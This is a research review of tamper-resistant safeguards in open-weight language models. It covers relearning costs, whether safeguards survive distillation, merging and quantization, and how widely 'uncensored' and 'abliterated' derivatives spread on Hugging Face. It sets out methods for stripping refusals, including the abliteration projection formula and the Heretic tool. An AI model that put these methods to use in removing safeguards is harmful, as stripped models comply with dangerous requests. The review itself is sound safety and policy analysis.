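| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Fall over three years | Removal cost needed at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 1.4-fold | 2.7-fold | $27,000 |
| Hardware, and algorithms threefold | 4.2-fold | 74-fold | $740,000 |
| Hardware, and algorithms sixfold | 8.4-fold | 593-fold | $5.9 million |

Even under the mildest assumption, a safeguard would have to be about 140 times as expensive to remove as the filter in *Deep Ignorance*. Under the others, it would have to be about 3,700 or 30,000 times as expensive.

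The last two rows probably overstate how fast relearning gets cheaper. The algorithmic estimates describe how much less computing a new model needs to reach a given level of ability. Some of that gain comes from better architectures and pretraining data, which don't help an attacker who fine-tunes a three-year-old model, because its architecture and pretraining are already fixed. Better optimizers, more efficient software and better-chosen fine-tuning data would still help. The true rate for relearning therefore lies between 1.4-fold and the full rate, and neither algorithmic estimate measures it.

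Computing may not be the attacker's largest expense. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data could become the bottleneck, and note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. That sum includes paying experts to write the questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the datasets came from PubMed, a public database. Texts with dangerous details would be harder to obtain than these stand-ins. Cheaper chips don't automatically make data cheaper, although AI systems that can search and sort the literature should reduce its cost.

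The $10,000 threshold is arbitrary. That cost might deter a hobbyist, but anyone who can pay for a laboratory to make a biological weapon could probably afford it.

### Training from scratch as a ceiling

No safeguard, not even a perfect self-destruction defense, can raise an attacker's costs above the cost of training a new model from scratch, because the attacker could do that instead.

That ceiling is low for the models in *Deep Ignorance*. One training run took about 15,600 H100 GPU-hours, or roughly $62,500 at $4 an hour. No safeguard on a model of this kind could therefore make an attacker spend the $740,000 or $5.9 million in the table, because the attacker would train a replacement instead.

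Improvements in algorithms do apply in full to training from scratch, so the ceiling falls quickly. Starting from $62,500, it drops below $10,000 after about five and a half years if only hardware improves, but after 15 months at the 4.2-fold rate and 10 months at the 8.4-fold rate. While a developer spends years perfecting a safeguard for a small model, the ceiling might fall below the cost the safeguard was meant to impose.

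The cost of relearning has a lower ceiling for a filtered model, since the attacker already has everything else the model learned and has to supply only what is missing. The strict filter removed 8 to 9% of documents. If these were of average length, training on all of them once would cost about $5,300. The measured cost of relearning is $50 to $200, only 1 to 4% of that, presumably because most of the removed documents were irrelevant to the test.

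A frontier model costs far more to train, so its ceiling is much higher. Safeguards on such a model could also be much more expensive to remove, but that depends on how the cost of relearning changes with model size.

### Whether larger models cost more to retrain

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering the training data suppressed medical knowledge more strongly in larger models. Hiding medical words during training left the largest model predicting medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents instead left it equal to an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. But larger models needed less fine-tuning, relative to their pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered models.

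Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens operations, so each token takes more compute in a larger model, and a smaller share of a larger total can still be more compute. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) counted how many tokens of medical text filtered models had to train on to predict such text as well as the unfiltered model. They also tested supplementing filtering with one step of gradient ascent on removed medical documents every 50 pretraining steps, to make the model worse at predicting them.

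| Parameters | Millions of tokens to undo filtering | Millions of tokens to undo filtering plus suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 2.09 |

With filtering alone, models of different sizes needed about the same number of tokens to relearn the capability. The largest model has nine times as many parameters as the smallest, so relearning took about seven times as much compute. Its pretraining took 83 times as much, because Glarou and Jaggi also trained larger models on more data. Relearning therefore took more compute as models grew, but a smaller share of their pretraining compute, as Rathi and Radford had found.

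Maiwald and colleagues found a steeper rise in protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data, then fine-tuned the models on those proteins until they predicted viral sequences as well as unfiltered models did. This took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs (billion billion operations) for models with 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 for 650 million, and 14 to 24 for 3 billion. The 650-million-parameter model became slightly worse at predicting other proteins, but the loss was less than a tenth of its gain on viral proteins, so filtering created very little coupling.

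In these protein models, the share of pretraining needed for recovery grew with model size, which Maiwald and colleagues note is the opposite of Rathi and Radford's result. The experimental design may explain part of the conflict, since all the protein models had the same amount of pretraining data. It can't explain all of it, because the larger protein models also needed more tokens to recover, while the larger language models in *DETER* did not. Even so, restoring the largest protein model cost only $47 to $79.

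If cost rises in proportion to size, a rough extrapolation from $200 at 6.9 billion parameters suggests that a filtered model would need about 950 billion parameters before removal cost $27,000, the lowest requirement in the earlier table. If removal costs $50 at 6.9 billion parameters, the model would need 3.8 trillion.

Suppression during pretraining could improve those odds. In a billion-parameter model, it made relearning take 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone did, with little change in how well the model predicted general text. The model did somewhat worse on biology questions, which test related knowledge, than with filtering alone. If the same factor held for larger models, 47 to 190 billion parameters would be enough, but that is a big assumption to base on models this small. Training a billion-parameter model on two million tokens takes less than a minute on one H100. Relearning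 was measured by how well the model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on picking up their style. But the suppressed model stayed worse than the filtered one at medical questions throughout a longer attack, so it had to relearn more than style.

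## Experiments on inheritance through distillation, merging and compression

Coupling safeguards to capabilities protects a model's lineage only if derivatives inherit the coupling. Most people who make derivatives don't want to remove safeguards, but others can build on what they publish. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a SEAM model on medical notes and shares the result. If SEAM's link between harmful training and damage to the model did not survive the hospital's training, anyone who wants a variant without safeguards can start from the hospital's copy.

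A derivative that refuses harmful requests and does well on exams has kept the safeguard and the capability, but only an attack shows whether it has also inherited the coupling between them. To test inheritance, a researcher therefore has to make the derivative and then attack it, and very few experiments do both.

### Harmless fine-tuning

A derivative made by harmless fine-tuning starts with everything in the released weights, and training on an ordinary task then changes them in ways the developer did not choose. Protected models can usually still learn such tasks, as the SEAM, SDD and CTRAP papers found, but models protected with SpecDef can't.

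Refusals survive less well. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more harmful while barely reducing their general ability. Coupling should instead make a model lose general ability when it loses its safeguards.

The RepNoise experiments come closest to a full test of inheritance because they included another attack on the model after harmless training. The model mostly kept its resistance, but in outside tests, training on other harmless data removed much of it. Whether resistance is inherited therefore seems to depend on what the harmless data contain, which a developer can't know in advance. The harmless-use experiments on SEAM, SDD and CTRAP measured what the models learned, but didn't test whether a later attack would still damage them. Harmless fine-tuning moves a SEAM model away from the weights at which its gradients were opposed.

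### Distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The student can copy the teacher's written answers or, if the distiller has the teacher's weights, the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token. A company might use distillation to get a smaller model that runs on a phone.

The teacher's outputs reflect what it can do, but not how its weights would respond to further training. In the two-weight example that illustrates SpecDef, the pairs (100, 0.01) and (1, 1) both give an output of 1, so training a student to output 1 doesn't favor the lopsided pair. Similarly, a new student of a SEAM model would probably acquire its abilities without the trap. Rosati and colleagues' threat model for SpecDef excludes attackers who have the resources to distill the model or train one from scratch.

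The best evidence on what students inherit comes from Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean text, and a second model on English alone. They then trained two students to imitate the English-only model, one starting from random weights and the other from the bilingual model's weights. Both students ended up with almost the same outputs as their teacher. But when the researchers trained all three on Korean for 500 steps, the student that started from the bilingual weights learned it much faster than the other student and the teacher, which learned at about the same speed. The researchers found the same pattern in arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

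Two models can behave almost identically but differ greatly in how easily an attacker can retrain them, depending on what their starting weights already contained.

Lee and colleagues also tried teachers that had learned the unwanted skill and then unlearned it, using RMU and two other methods. Fine-tuning quickly restored the skill in these teachers, but students that started from random weights learned it much more slowly, in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the data. The students can't have inherited this resistance from their teachers, because the teachers had less of it. They had never learned the skill, because the teachers' outputs no longer showed it.

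A student can also start partway between the old weights and random ones:

starting weights = (1 − α) × teacher's weights + α × β × random noise

Here β sets the size of the noise. As α rose, students became harder to retrain but took more computing to train. At the strongest settings, they matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60 to 80% of the computing. The method also slowed relearning of WMDP's hazardous knowledge in Gemma-2-2B, but MMLU scores were 4.9% lower on average. Lee and colleagues trained these students on 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining used, and they suspect this training was too short.

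The discussion above concerns missing knowledge. Refusals are likely to behave differently, because a new student learns to refuse only if its training data include refusals. Someone who distills a model's answers about mathematics and coding could unintentionally produce a capable student that rarely refuses. Casper and colleagues list distillation among the changes known to impair safety.

### Models that are hard to distill

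Companies that sell access to a model have a commercial reason to prevent distillation. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes rewriting the teacher model's written reasoning. The goal is for students that learn from the protected outputs to lose a lot of accuracy while the teacher loses very little. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, instead change the model's activations when a query looks malicious, which alters the style of its answers. In their experiments, this consistently made students worse and left most of the model's answers correct.

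Both methods intervene while the developer's servers produce the answers. Someone who has the weights can run the model without either method, just as they can leave out a content filter.

Other researchers have tried to build the protection into the teacher. *Towards Undistillable Models by Minimizing Conditional Mutual Information* (2025) follows work on "nasty teachers", models meant to be useless for teaching students. It also cites a 2022 reply to that work, *Distilling the Undistillable*. An open-weight assistant is harder to protect this way because it has to give good answers to be worth releasing, and those answers are good training data.

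### Merging safe and unsafe models

Merging combines the weights of models that share a base, usually with little or no further training. A common method takes the change that fine-tuning made to the base in each model, adds the changes together and scales the total:

merged weights = base weights + λ × (change 1 + change 2 + …)

The person doing the merging chooses λ.

Refusal behavior can survive merging when every source model has it. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) tested merges of all ten pairs of five task-specific Llama 2 models, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters. The merged models did not comply with any of the plainly worded harmful requests in a standard set.

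By contrast, merging with a model that lacks safety training can weaken a safeguard while leaving hazardous knowledge in place. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged two chat models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B, with their own base models in varying proportions. As the share of the base model rose, scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base models' level, between 43 and 60%. Qwen's score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed between 60 and 62% throughout.

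The paper argues that such a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download. That doesn't follow, because a merge could lose the chat model's refusals but keep its skill at following instructions, and so could answer harmful questions more usefully than the base model.

Merging can also restore safety that fine-tuning has weakened. *SafeMERGE* (2025) does this by merging selected layers with those of a safety-trained model. The effect of merging on a safeguard therefore depends on the other models in the merge and how much each contributes. It is still unclear how merging would affect a coupling like SEAM's, because averaging moves the weights a long way in one step, to a point where the gradients may no longer be opposed.

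### Models altered so that merging ruins them

Several groups have built models that fail when someone merges them with other models. The groups mainly want to stop people from copying a specialized skill for free, so their experiments measure accuracy instead of safety. These models are still relevant because they are designed so that a forbidden change damages them.

Wei, Yu and Sakuma (2025), in *Disrupting Model Merging*, protect a model from being merged by reordering the neurons in its feed-forward blocks and rescaling its attention weights, with compensating changes that keep its outputs the same. Suppose a layer has one neuron for edges and one for colors, and the protected copy has them in the opposite order. Each version works alone, but their average mixes edges and colors in both positions. When the researchers merged an image classifier with six others, accuracy was 84.1% without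 the protection and 7.1% with it. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to recognize emotions, the figures were 97.6% and 21.4%.

An attacker who knew about the method could undo most of it and reach 80.3% on the image task. Setting a random tenth of the weights to zero limited the attacker to 64.4%. Distillation still worked against this strengthened version. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the public base model on the protected model's answers, merged the result, and got 82.3%. The fine-tuned model had learned the skill without the protection. This is the most direct evidence that distillation removes a coupling built into the weights, though it comes from an image classifier with one narrow skill.

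Wei and colleagues expect distillation to work against any protection that preserves the unmerged model's performance. They consider this impractical because distillation costs more than fine-tuning a new model for the same skill. This is much less reassuring for a general assistant, which would cost far more to replace.

Later protections had similar weaknesses. *Model Unmerging* (2025) reports that attackers can often restore up to 95% of performance in models protected by the method of Wei and colleagues, and proposes a replacement, Merge-Lock. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) applies protection both during and after fine-tuning. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Vulnerability of Parameter-Level Defenses to Model Merging*, then largely reversed several protections, including Merge-Lock, by exploiting how closely a fine-tuned model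 resembles its public base model. On three tasks with Qwen2-7B, merged models averaged 49.1% without protection, 2.3% with Merge-Lock and 49.0% after the attack.

Guo and colleagues' own defense moves some of the weights further from the base during fine-tuning. Under the same attack, it kept merged image classifiers to 27.4%, compared with 67.2% for unprotected ones. The result is promising, but they designed the defense specifically to resist this attack.

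The merge protection most like a self-destruction defense comes from Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*. Let L(s) be the model's loss when someone multiplies its fine-tuned change by s. In simplified form, training minimizes

L(1) − λ × L(s), for random values of s not close to 1

where λ now sets the weight of the second term. The model works at full scale and fails at other scales. Averaging eight models multiplies each change by one-eighth, so it should trigger the failure.

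Before merging, protected image classifiers were as accurate as ordinary ones, at 88.1%. After they were merged with seven unprotected models, accuracy was 23 to 42%, depending on the merging method, compared with 48 to 55% without protection. Fine-tuning the merged model on relevant data raised accuracy to only 45.5%, compared with 56.9% for an unprotected merge. Performance also collapsed in merges of Llama-3.1-8B models fine-tuned for mathematics.

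Like SpecDef, these protections are indiscriminate as safety measures, because they would ruin a merge meant to restore refusals as well as one meant to remove them. They also don't pass a safeguard on to derivatives, since a successful protection leaves no working merged model to inherit it.

### Compression

Quantization compresses a model by rounding its weights to a smaller set of values, which lets large models run on ordinary hardware. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero. Both are meant to preserve the model's behavior. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes them as common changes to open models.

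Rounding can nevertheless undo unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that storing weights in 4 bits tended to bring back knowledge a model had unlearned, while 8-bit models behaved much like full-precision ones. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. If the values available with 4 bits are 0.1 apart, both numbers round to 0.3 and the change disappears. With 8 bits there are 16 times as many values, about 0.006 apart, so the change survives. A coupling that depends on similarly small changes could disappear the same way, but one that involves larger changes might not.

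SpecDef has the opposite problem. Rosati and colleagues tried quantization as an attack on it and found that the model immediately became numerically unstable, because simple rounding can't represent the wide range of values that SpecDef creates. This makes SpecDef less suitable for developers who want people to run a model but not adapt it, since many people need to compress a large model before they can run it.

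Pruning the weights most important for safety can remove a model's refusals while leaving it useful, as in the Llama 2 chat models. Work on watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify a model's text, suggests that ordinary pruning may do less harm. *MarkTune* (2025) trains a watermark into the weights. Its detection rate fell from 96% to 84% after pruning, 75% after 8-bit quantization and 58% after merging, while the quality of the text hardly changed. This shows that a trained property can weaken in a derivative that otherwise seems to work normally, although a watermark is not itself a safeguard.

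Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that nobody had yet studied merging, pruning, quantization or distillation adversarially in combination with tamper-resistant training. The coupling column below is therefore mostly empty.

| Route | Safeguard passes on? | Capability passes on? | Coupling passes on? | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless fine-tuning | Partly; refusals often weaken | Yes, except with SpecDef | Untested for SEAM, SDD and CTRAP; RepNoise's resistance, a form of anchoring, survived some tasks | Strong for refusals, weak for resistance to later attacks |
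| Distillation into a new model | Unlearned skills stay absent; refusals untested | Yes, with enough training | Untested for safeguards; probably not | Moderate for unlearning, from small models |
| Distillation into an existing model | Outputs can match the teacher's, but hidden skills remain | Yes | Untested for safeguards; one merge protection was lost | Moderate for hidden skills, weak for coupling |
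| Merging | Yes among safety-trained models; fades when mixed with a base model | Usually, unless a merge protection works | Untested for safeguards | Moderate, from a few model families |
| Quantization | Unlearning mostly survives at 8 bits but often fails at 4 | Mostly, but SpecDef models break | Untested | Moderate for unlearning, weak otherwise |
| Pruning | No, if aimed at safety weights; ordinary pruning untested | Mostly | Untested | Moderate for targeted pruning, weak otherwise |

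## Observation: released models and their public derivatives

No widely used open-weight model appears to tie its safeguards to its capabilities, and derivatives can inherit this coupling only from a model that has it. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no tamper-resistant safeguards in OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok 1, Alibaba's Qwen3, or the models DeepSeek and Z.ai had released.

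Casper and colleagues came to a similar result by reading technical reports. Among organizations that released a general-purpose model in 2025, they picked the ten with the most downloads on Hugging Face and read the report for each one's most downloaded release. None of the ten reports mentioned training for tamper resistance, and neither did the reports for six image and video generators. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer could have used a technique without describing it.

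Both reviews stop at models from 2025. The evidence for 2026 is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, wrote in July in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that no open-weight laboratory had convincingly demonstrated in public a model whose refusals cannot be removed without destroying the capability. This is coupling, though Hadley does not use the term. In May, Google responded to a Financial Times investigation of models with their guardrails removed, which appeared in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The company called the removal of refusals "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and did not point to any defense in its own models.

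### What developers do instead

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI adversarially fine-tuned the model to test what an attacker could do with it, and published a separate paper about the results. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model with a reported test of this kind. Hadley was not aware of any major release whose developer had published an attempt to remove the model's guardrails, but seems to have overlooked gpt-oss.

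The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, recommends such tests in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, which names audits with full access to the weights as one of the two most important techniques for open models. A developer can use an audit to judge how dangerous a variant with its safeguards removed would be, and so whether to release the model at all, but the audit doesn't make such a variant harder to produce.

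The institute's other favored technique, choosing the training data, is also the safeguard that developers report most often. Casper and colleagues found it mentioned in six of the ten reports they read. Alibaba and Google gave it one to three sentences; OpenAI, NVIDIA and Microsoft gave it a paragraph; and IBM gave it a section. Some of these passages describe safety training late in development, not the filtering of pretraining data that worked in *Deep Ignorance*. The institute adds that the public doesn't know how developers filter data or how well the filtering works. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago objected in the Financial Times story that a model without dangerous knowledge may be unable to detect when someone is using it for harm.

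Several companies, including Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and IBM (Granite Guardian), publish separate filters alongside their models, but users can leave these out. According to a person close to Meta, the company assesses its models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations.

### Why developers have not adopted coupling

The reasons on record come mostly from researchers, since developers have said little. The most important is probably doubt about durability. In August 2025, the UK AI Security Institute held that anyone could undo the current methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. Casper and colleagues list three possible explanations for why technical reports don't mention these techniques: developers don't use them, developers use them without saying so, or effective techniques don't exist yet. Outside tests of TAR,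 RepNoise and the other methods support the third explanation, which would be enough to explain why developers don't use them.

Incentives are also weak. Casper and colleagues describe work on such safeguards as risky for researchers, with limited reward, because any safeguard will resist tampering only up to a point. They also say private companies currently have little incentive to develop robust ones. A company that added TAR would sell every user a weaker model, while most of the benefit would go to people who are not its customers. The rest of the industry does not push companies to add such safeguards either. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on open-weight AI, found no commonly adopted standards and large differences between developers' safety practices.

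Another objection is that these defenses could harm legitimate fine-tuning. Organizations choose open models partly for control, as Hadley notes, and they have less control over a model that breaks or degrades when they adapt it. The developer would lose out too, because people judge an open model's success by its downloads and derivatives. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks about 1,500 prominent open language models, uses Hugging Face downloads as its main measure of adoption. SpecDef would block most fine-tuned derivatives and many compressed ones. The objection is weaker against SEAM and CTRAP, which allowed harmless fine-tuning in their designers' tests.

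### The shape of public lineages

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) draws on the public records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Many uploaders record which model theirs came from, and the paper uses these links to build family trees of models.

IBM's Granite 3.1, for instance, had 146 derivatives over several generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and the others by quantization. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had derivatives of their own. Many model family trees have this broad, shallow shape, but some lineages run to nearly 40 generations. A coupling that survived one round of fine-tuning or compression would therefore reach many derivatives, but not those in the deepest branches.

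*Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) found that 52 of 4,121 base models, or 1.3%, accounted for 80% of fine-tuned models. If tying safeguards to capabilities worked, a small number of developers could bring it to most public derivatives.

Laufer and colleagues also found that the license changed between parent and child in about 15% of the 320,065 pairs with recorded licenses, mostly from restrictive to permissive. The Gemma license forbids certain uses, such as sexual chatbots, and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms. When derivatives of Gemma change license, they most often switch to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. The new license may well violate the original terms, but someone who finds only the derivative might never learn that those terms exist.

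A derivative's model card, the page that describes the model and its risks, is about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives have cards whose wording indicates that they were generated automatically. Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parents, and increasingly list only English.

The records of two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent's. Random changes would produce the opposite pattern, so Laufer and colleagues infer that something pushes derivatives in a common direction, perhaps the market or developers' habits. The similarity could also arise because most people use the same few fine-tuning programs, which fill in the same fields. The study is good evidence that written restrictions get lost along a lineage, but it compared descriptions of models and not their behavior, so it did not test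 whether refusals are lost too.

### Variants advertised as uncensored

People who remove a model's safeguards usually label the result with terms such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", so researchers can search for these models. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched with a list of keywords. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) also used keywords, then had GPT-5 sort the results. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of cybercrime, and *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story published by Michigan Public, also give counts.

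| Source | Data up to | What was counted | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | March 2025 | Uncensored models | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories with matching keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Compressed copies of uncensored models | 8,164 |
| Michigan Public | May 2026 | Abliterated models | Over 6,000 |

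These numbers are small for Hugging Face. The 11,598 models in the first row came from a pool of more than 700,000 language models, so fewer than 2% were uncensored.

Their share of downloads is harder to estimate. Sokhansanj counted 43.1 million downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million of a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million. The prominent models in *The ATOM Report* had over three billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. The two totals are about 1.4% and 6% of that figure. These percentages are only rough, because the studies cover different periods and define "uncensored" differently.

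The number of stripped models is growing quickly. In late 2025 Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that removes refusals with a single command. 10a Labs counted about 89 new original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before Heretic appeared and about 338 a month afterwards. Heretic accounted for 54% of the new ones in the first quarter of 2026. By May, according to Weidmann, users had made more than 3,500 models with it, and these had 13 million downloads.

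Most uncensored repositories hold copies of models that someone else had already stripped of safeguards. People quantize a stripped model so that it runs on a laptop and upload it again, on average 2.4 times per original. One prolific account, huihui-ai, published 192 originals, which others turned into about 1,800 compressed copies. Making a copy doesn't require removing the safeguards again, so a model whose safeguards are tied to its capabilities would have to withstand the most skilled person who tries to strip it, not just the typical one.

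Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, but removing such accounts may not take their models out of circulation. Hugging Face no longer hosts the second-largest account, Triangle104, or its models. 10a Labs says copies of Triangle104's 936 uploads persist elsewhere, but does not say how many.

### How people remove the safeguards

Heretic uses abliteration, which needs no fine-tuning. The usual method runs a model on requests that it refuses and requests that it answers, and compares the hidden states. The average difference between them gives a "refusal direction", r. If r has length one, the program replaces each weight matrix W that writes to the hidden states with

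W − r rᵀ W

This deletes the component of the layer's output along r. The model can then no longer represent "I should refuse" in the usual way, while most of its other calculations stay about the same.

According to research that NPR cites, abliterated models on Hugging Face now outnumber models whose safeguards were removed by all other methods. Abliteration, the most popular method, might not trigger self-destruction defenses such as SEAM.

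Removing safeguards can also be very fast. Weidmann told the Financial Times that Gemma 4's safeguards were removed less than 90 minutes after its release. The newspaper's reporters used Heretic to strip Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware. Larger models take more work, but Hadley reports that people have stripped large open-weight systems within days of release, and cites an experiment on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.

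Models stripped of their safeguards often comply with unsafe requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the prompts, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. The modified models were not each paired with their own base model, so some of the gap may come from differences between the base models. In Hadley's tests with prompts about terrorism, two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

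It is less clear how much ability these variants lose. Hadley writes that abliterated models can degrade measurably, and that the results at frontier scale are uncertain. Sokhansanj describes earlier experiments in which removing safeguards did not substantially reduce general performance. Both rely on other people's work here, and neither gives a figure for the variants people actually download. A consistent loss would be a weak, accidental form of coupling in ordinary models, so it would be worth measuring on matched pairs.

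### What downloads and labels cannot show

Hugging Face does not publish downloads per user. One person may download a model hundreds of times a year by running it on a fresh cloud machine every morning, while another may download it once and serve it to thousands of people. Once downloaded, the model runs offline, where neither the developer nor Hugging Face can see how it is used. Sokhansanj also had no download figures for about a tenth of the repositories.

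Labels are not much more reliable. Sokhansanj's keywords included "roleplay" and "unlock", which can describe models with their refusals intact. 10a Labs did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgments. Both searches could also miss a stripped model if nothing in its name, tags or description indicated the change, although 10a Labs did review everything published by 15 prolific producers. Neither search could find private derivatives.

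Applications are a little closer to real use. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. But they averaged only about seven "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a like, so many probably have few users. New projects became much more common from mid-2025, months before Heretic appeared. 10a Labs connects the rise with Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command. Its library includes the Dolphin family of uncensored models, which 30% of the projects use. What people build seems to depend more on which uncensored models are easy to install than on how many exist.

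The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has released a coupled model that became popular, so there is no record of how people would treat one. They might remove its safeguards anyway and accept the damage to its capabilities, or they might ignore it and remove the safeguards from a different model.

Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of uncensored repositories before March 2025 to 1.4% afterwards, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's specialized training for reasoning may embed its safeguards more deeply. This is a guess based on upload counts, and Phi may simply have become less popular with people who remove safeguards from models.

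## Whether coupling could change which variants spread

No coupled model has become popular, so any forecast of how derivatives of one would spread has to rest on theory. Evolutionary theory applies because selection happens wherever individuals differ, pass on their differences and leave unequal numbers of copies. Public derivatives meet all three conditions. Some refuse harmful requests and others comply, a compressed copy of a variant stripped of its safeguards normally lacks them too, and a few models get thousands of copies while most get none.

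People select which AI models spread, so the closest biological parallel is a farmer breeding cattle. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy with the forces that determine whether an organism survives and reproduces. Nobody has measured the quantities the theory needs for AI models, so the numbers in the mathematical models below are illustrative.

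### Selecting for capability and safety together

A farmer who breeds only from the cows that give the most milk may also end up with less fertile cows, if the two traits tend to go together. The breeder's equation predicts such side effects. Russell Lande published a version for several traits in 1979, and in 1983 Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to measure the selection acting on each trait. For capability and safety, the equations are

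change in average capability = Vc × Sc + K × Ss

change in average safety = K × Sc + Vs × Ss

Vc and Vs are the variances, which measure how much models differ in capability and safety. K is the covariance, which is positive if more capable models tend to be safer. Sc and Ss measure selection, meaning how strongly each trait affects the number of copies when the other trait stays the same. Only inherited differences count toward the variances and the covariance.

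Suppose both variances are 1, selection for capability is 0.2, and selection for safety is −0.05, meaning users strongly prefer capable models and slightly prefer models that refuse less.

| Covariance | Change in capability | Change in safety |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| 0.25 | +0.19 | 0 |
| 0.5 | +0.175 | +0.05 |

Safety declines if the traits are independent, but rises by the same amount if their covariance is 0.5. In the second case, users still prefer the less safe of two equally capable models, but they also pick capable models, which are mostly the safe ones. The break-even covariance is 0.05 / 0.2, or 0.25.

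Coupling can create that covariance by making variants stripped of their safeguards less capable. If the safeguards are separable, a stripped variant is about as capable as its parent, so stripping adds almost nothing to the covariance.

A positive covariance between capability and safety among existing models would not be enough, however. Capable models might be safer just because rich companies spend money on both, and anyone who strips the safeguards from one of those models breaks the association immediately. Similarly, breeding can separate traits that happen to occur in the same animals within a few generations. Geneticists distinguish these from traits that go together because one gene affects both, which they call pleiotropy. Coupling is an attempt to engineer the equivalent of pleiotropy in a model, so that removing the safeguards also reduces capability.

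The equation also assumes that the variances and the covariance stay the same, which is reasonable for one generation of cattle but risky for AI models. A single new method of removing refusals without damaging capabilities could bring the covariance back to zero.

### A growth model for stripped variants

The breeder's equation treats safety as a matter of degree. It's often more natural to ask what share of a lineage's use goes to stripped variants, and whether that share is growing.

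Let v be the monthly growth that stripped variants gain from not refusing. Let c be the ability lost in stripping, in points on some exam, and b the monthly growth that users' preference for ability adds per point. Stripped variants then have a net advantage over intact ones of

v − b × c

each month. If their share of use is x, the odds x / (1 − x) are multiplied by e to the power of this number every month. Their share falls only if b × c is greater than v.

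The breeder's equation gives the same condition. If an intact variant counts as 1 for safety and a stripped one as 0, and x is the intact share, the variance in safety is x(1 − x) and its covariance with capability is c × x(1 − x). If selection acts on capability with strength b and on safety with strength −v, the intact share changes by x(1 − x) × (bc − v), so it grows when bc exceeds v.

Suppose that v is 0.1, b is 0.01 and stripped variants start with 1% of use.

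| Ability lost in stripping | Net monthly advantage | Stripped share after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | +0.10 | 10% |
| 5 points | +0.05 | 3.2% |
| 10 points | 0 | 1% |
| 20 points | −0.10 | 0.09% |

Stripped variants spread more slowly if they lose a little ability, and decline if they lose a lot. Experiments on self-destruction defenses produced losses on both sides of this example's break-even point. In the harshest attacks SEAM's designers ran, the attacker lost about 25 points, enough to make the stripped variant decline. When Zloczower and colleagues attacked CTRAP on Zephyr, the attacker lost only about seven, so the stripped variant would still have spread.

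People differ enormously in how much they want a model that never refuses, and a single value of v hides this. Suppose that 95% of use comes from people for whom v is 0.02, and 5% from people for whom it is 0.5. Stripped models score 20 points lower, so b × c is 0.2. The first group drifts toward intact models and the second toward stripped ones. In the long run, stripped variants get about 5% of use, all from the second group. The average v is only 0.044, so treating everyone as one group would have led us to predict that stripped variants disappear.

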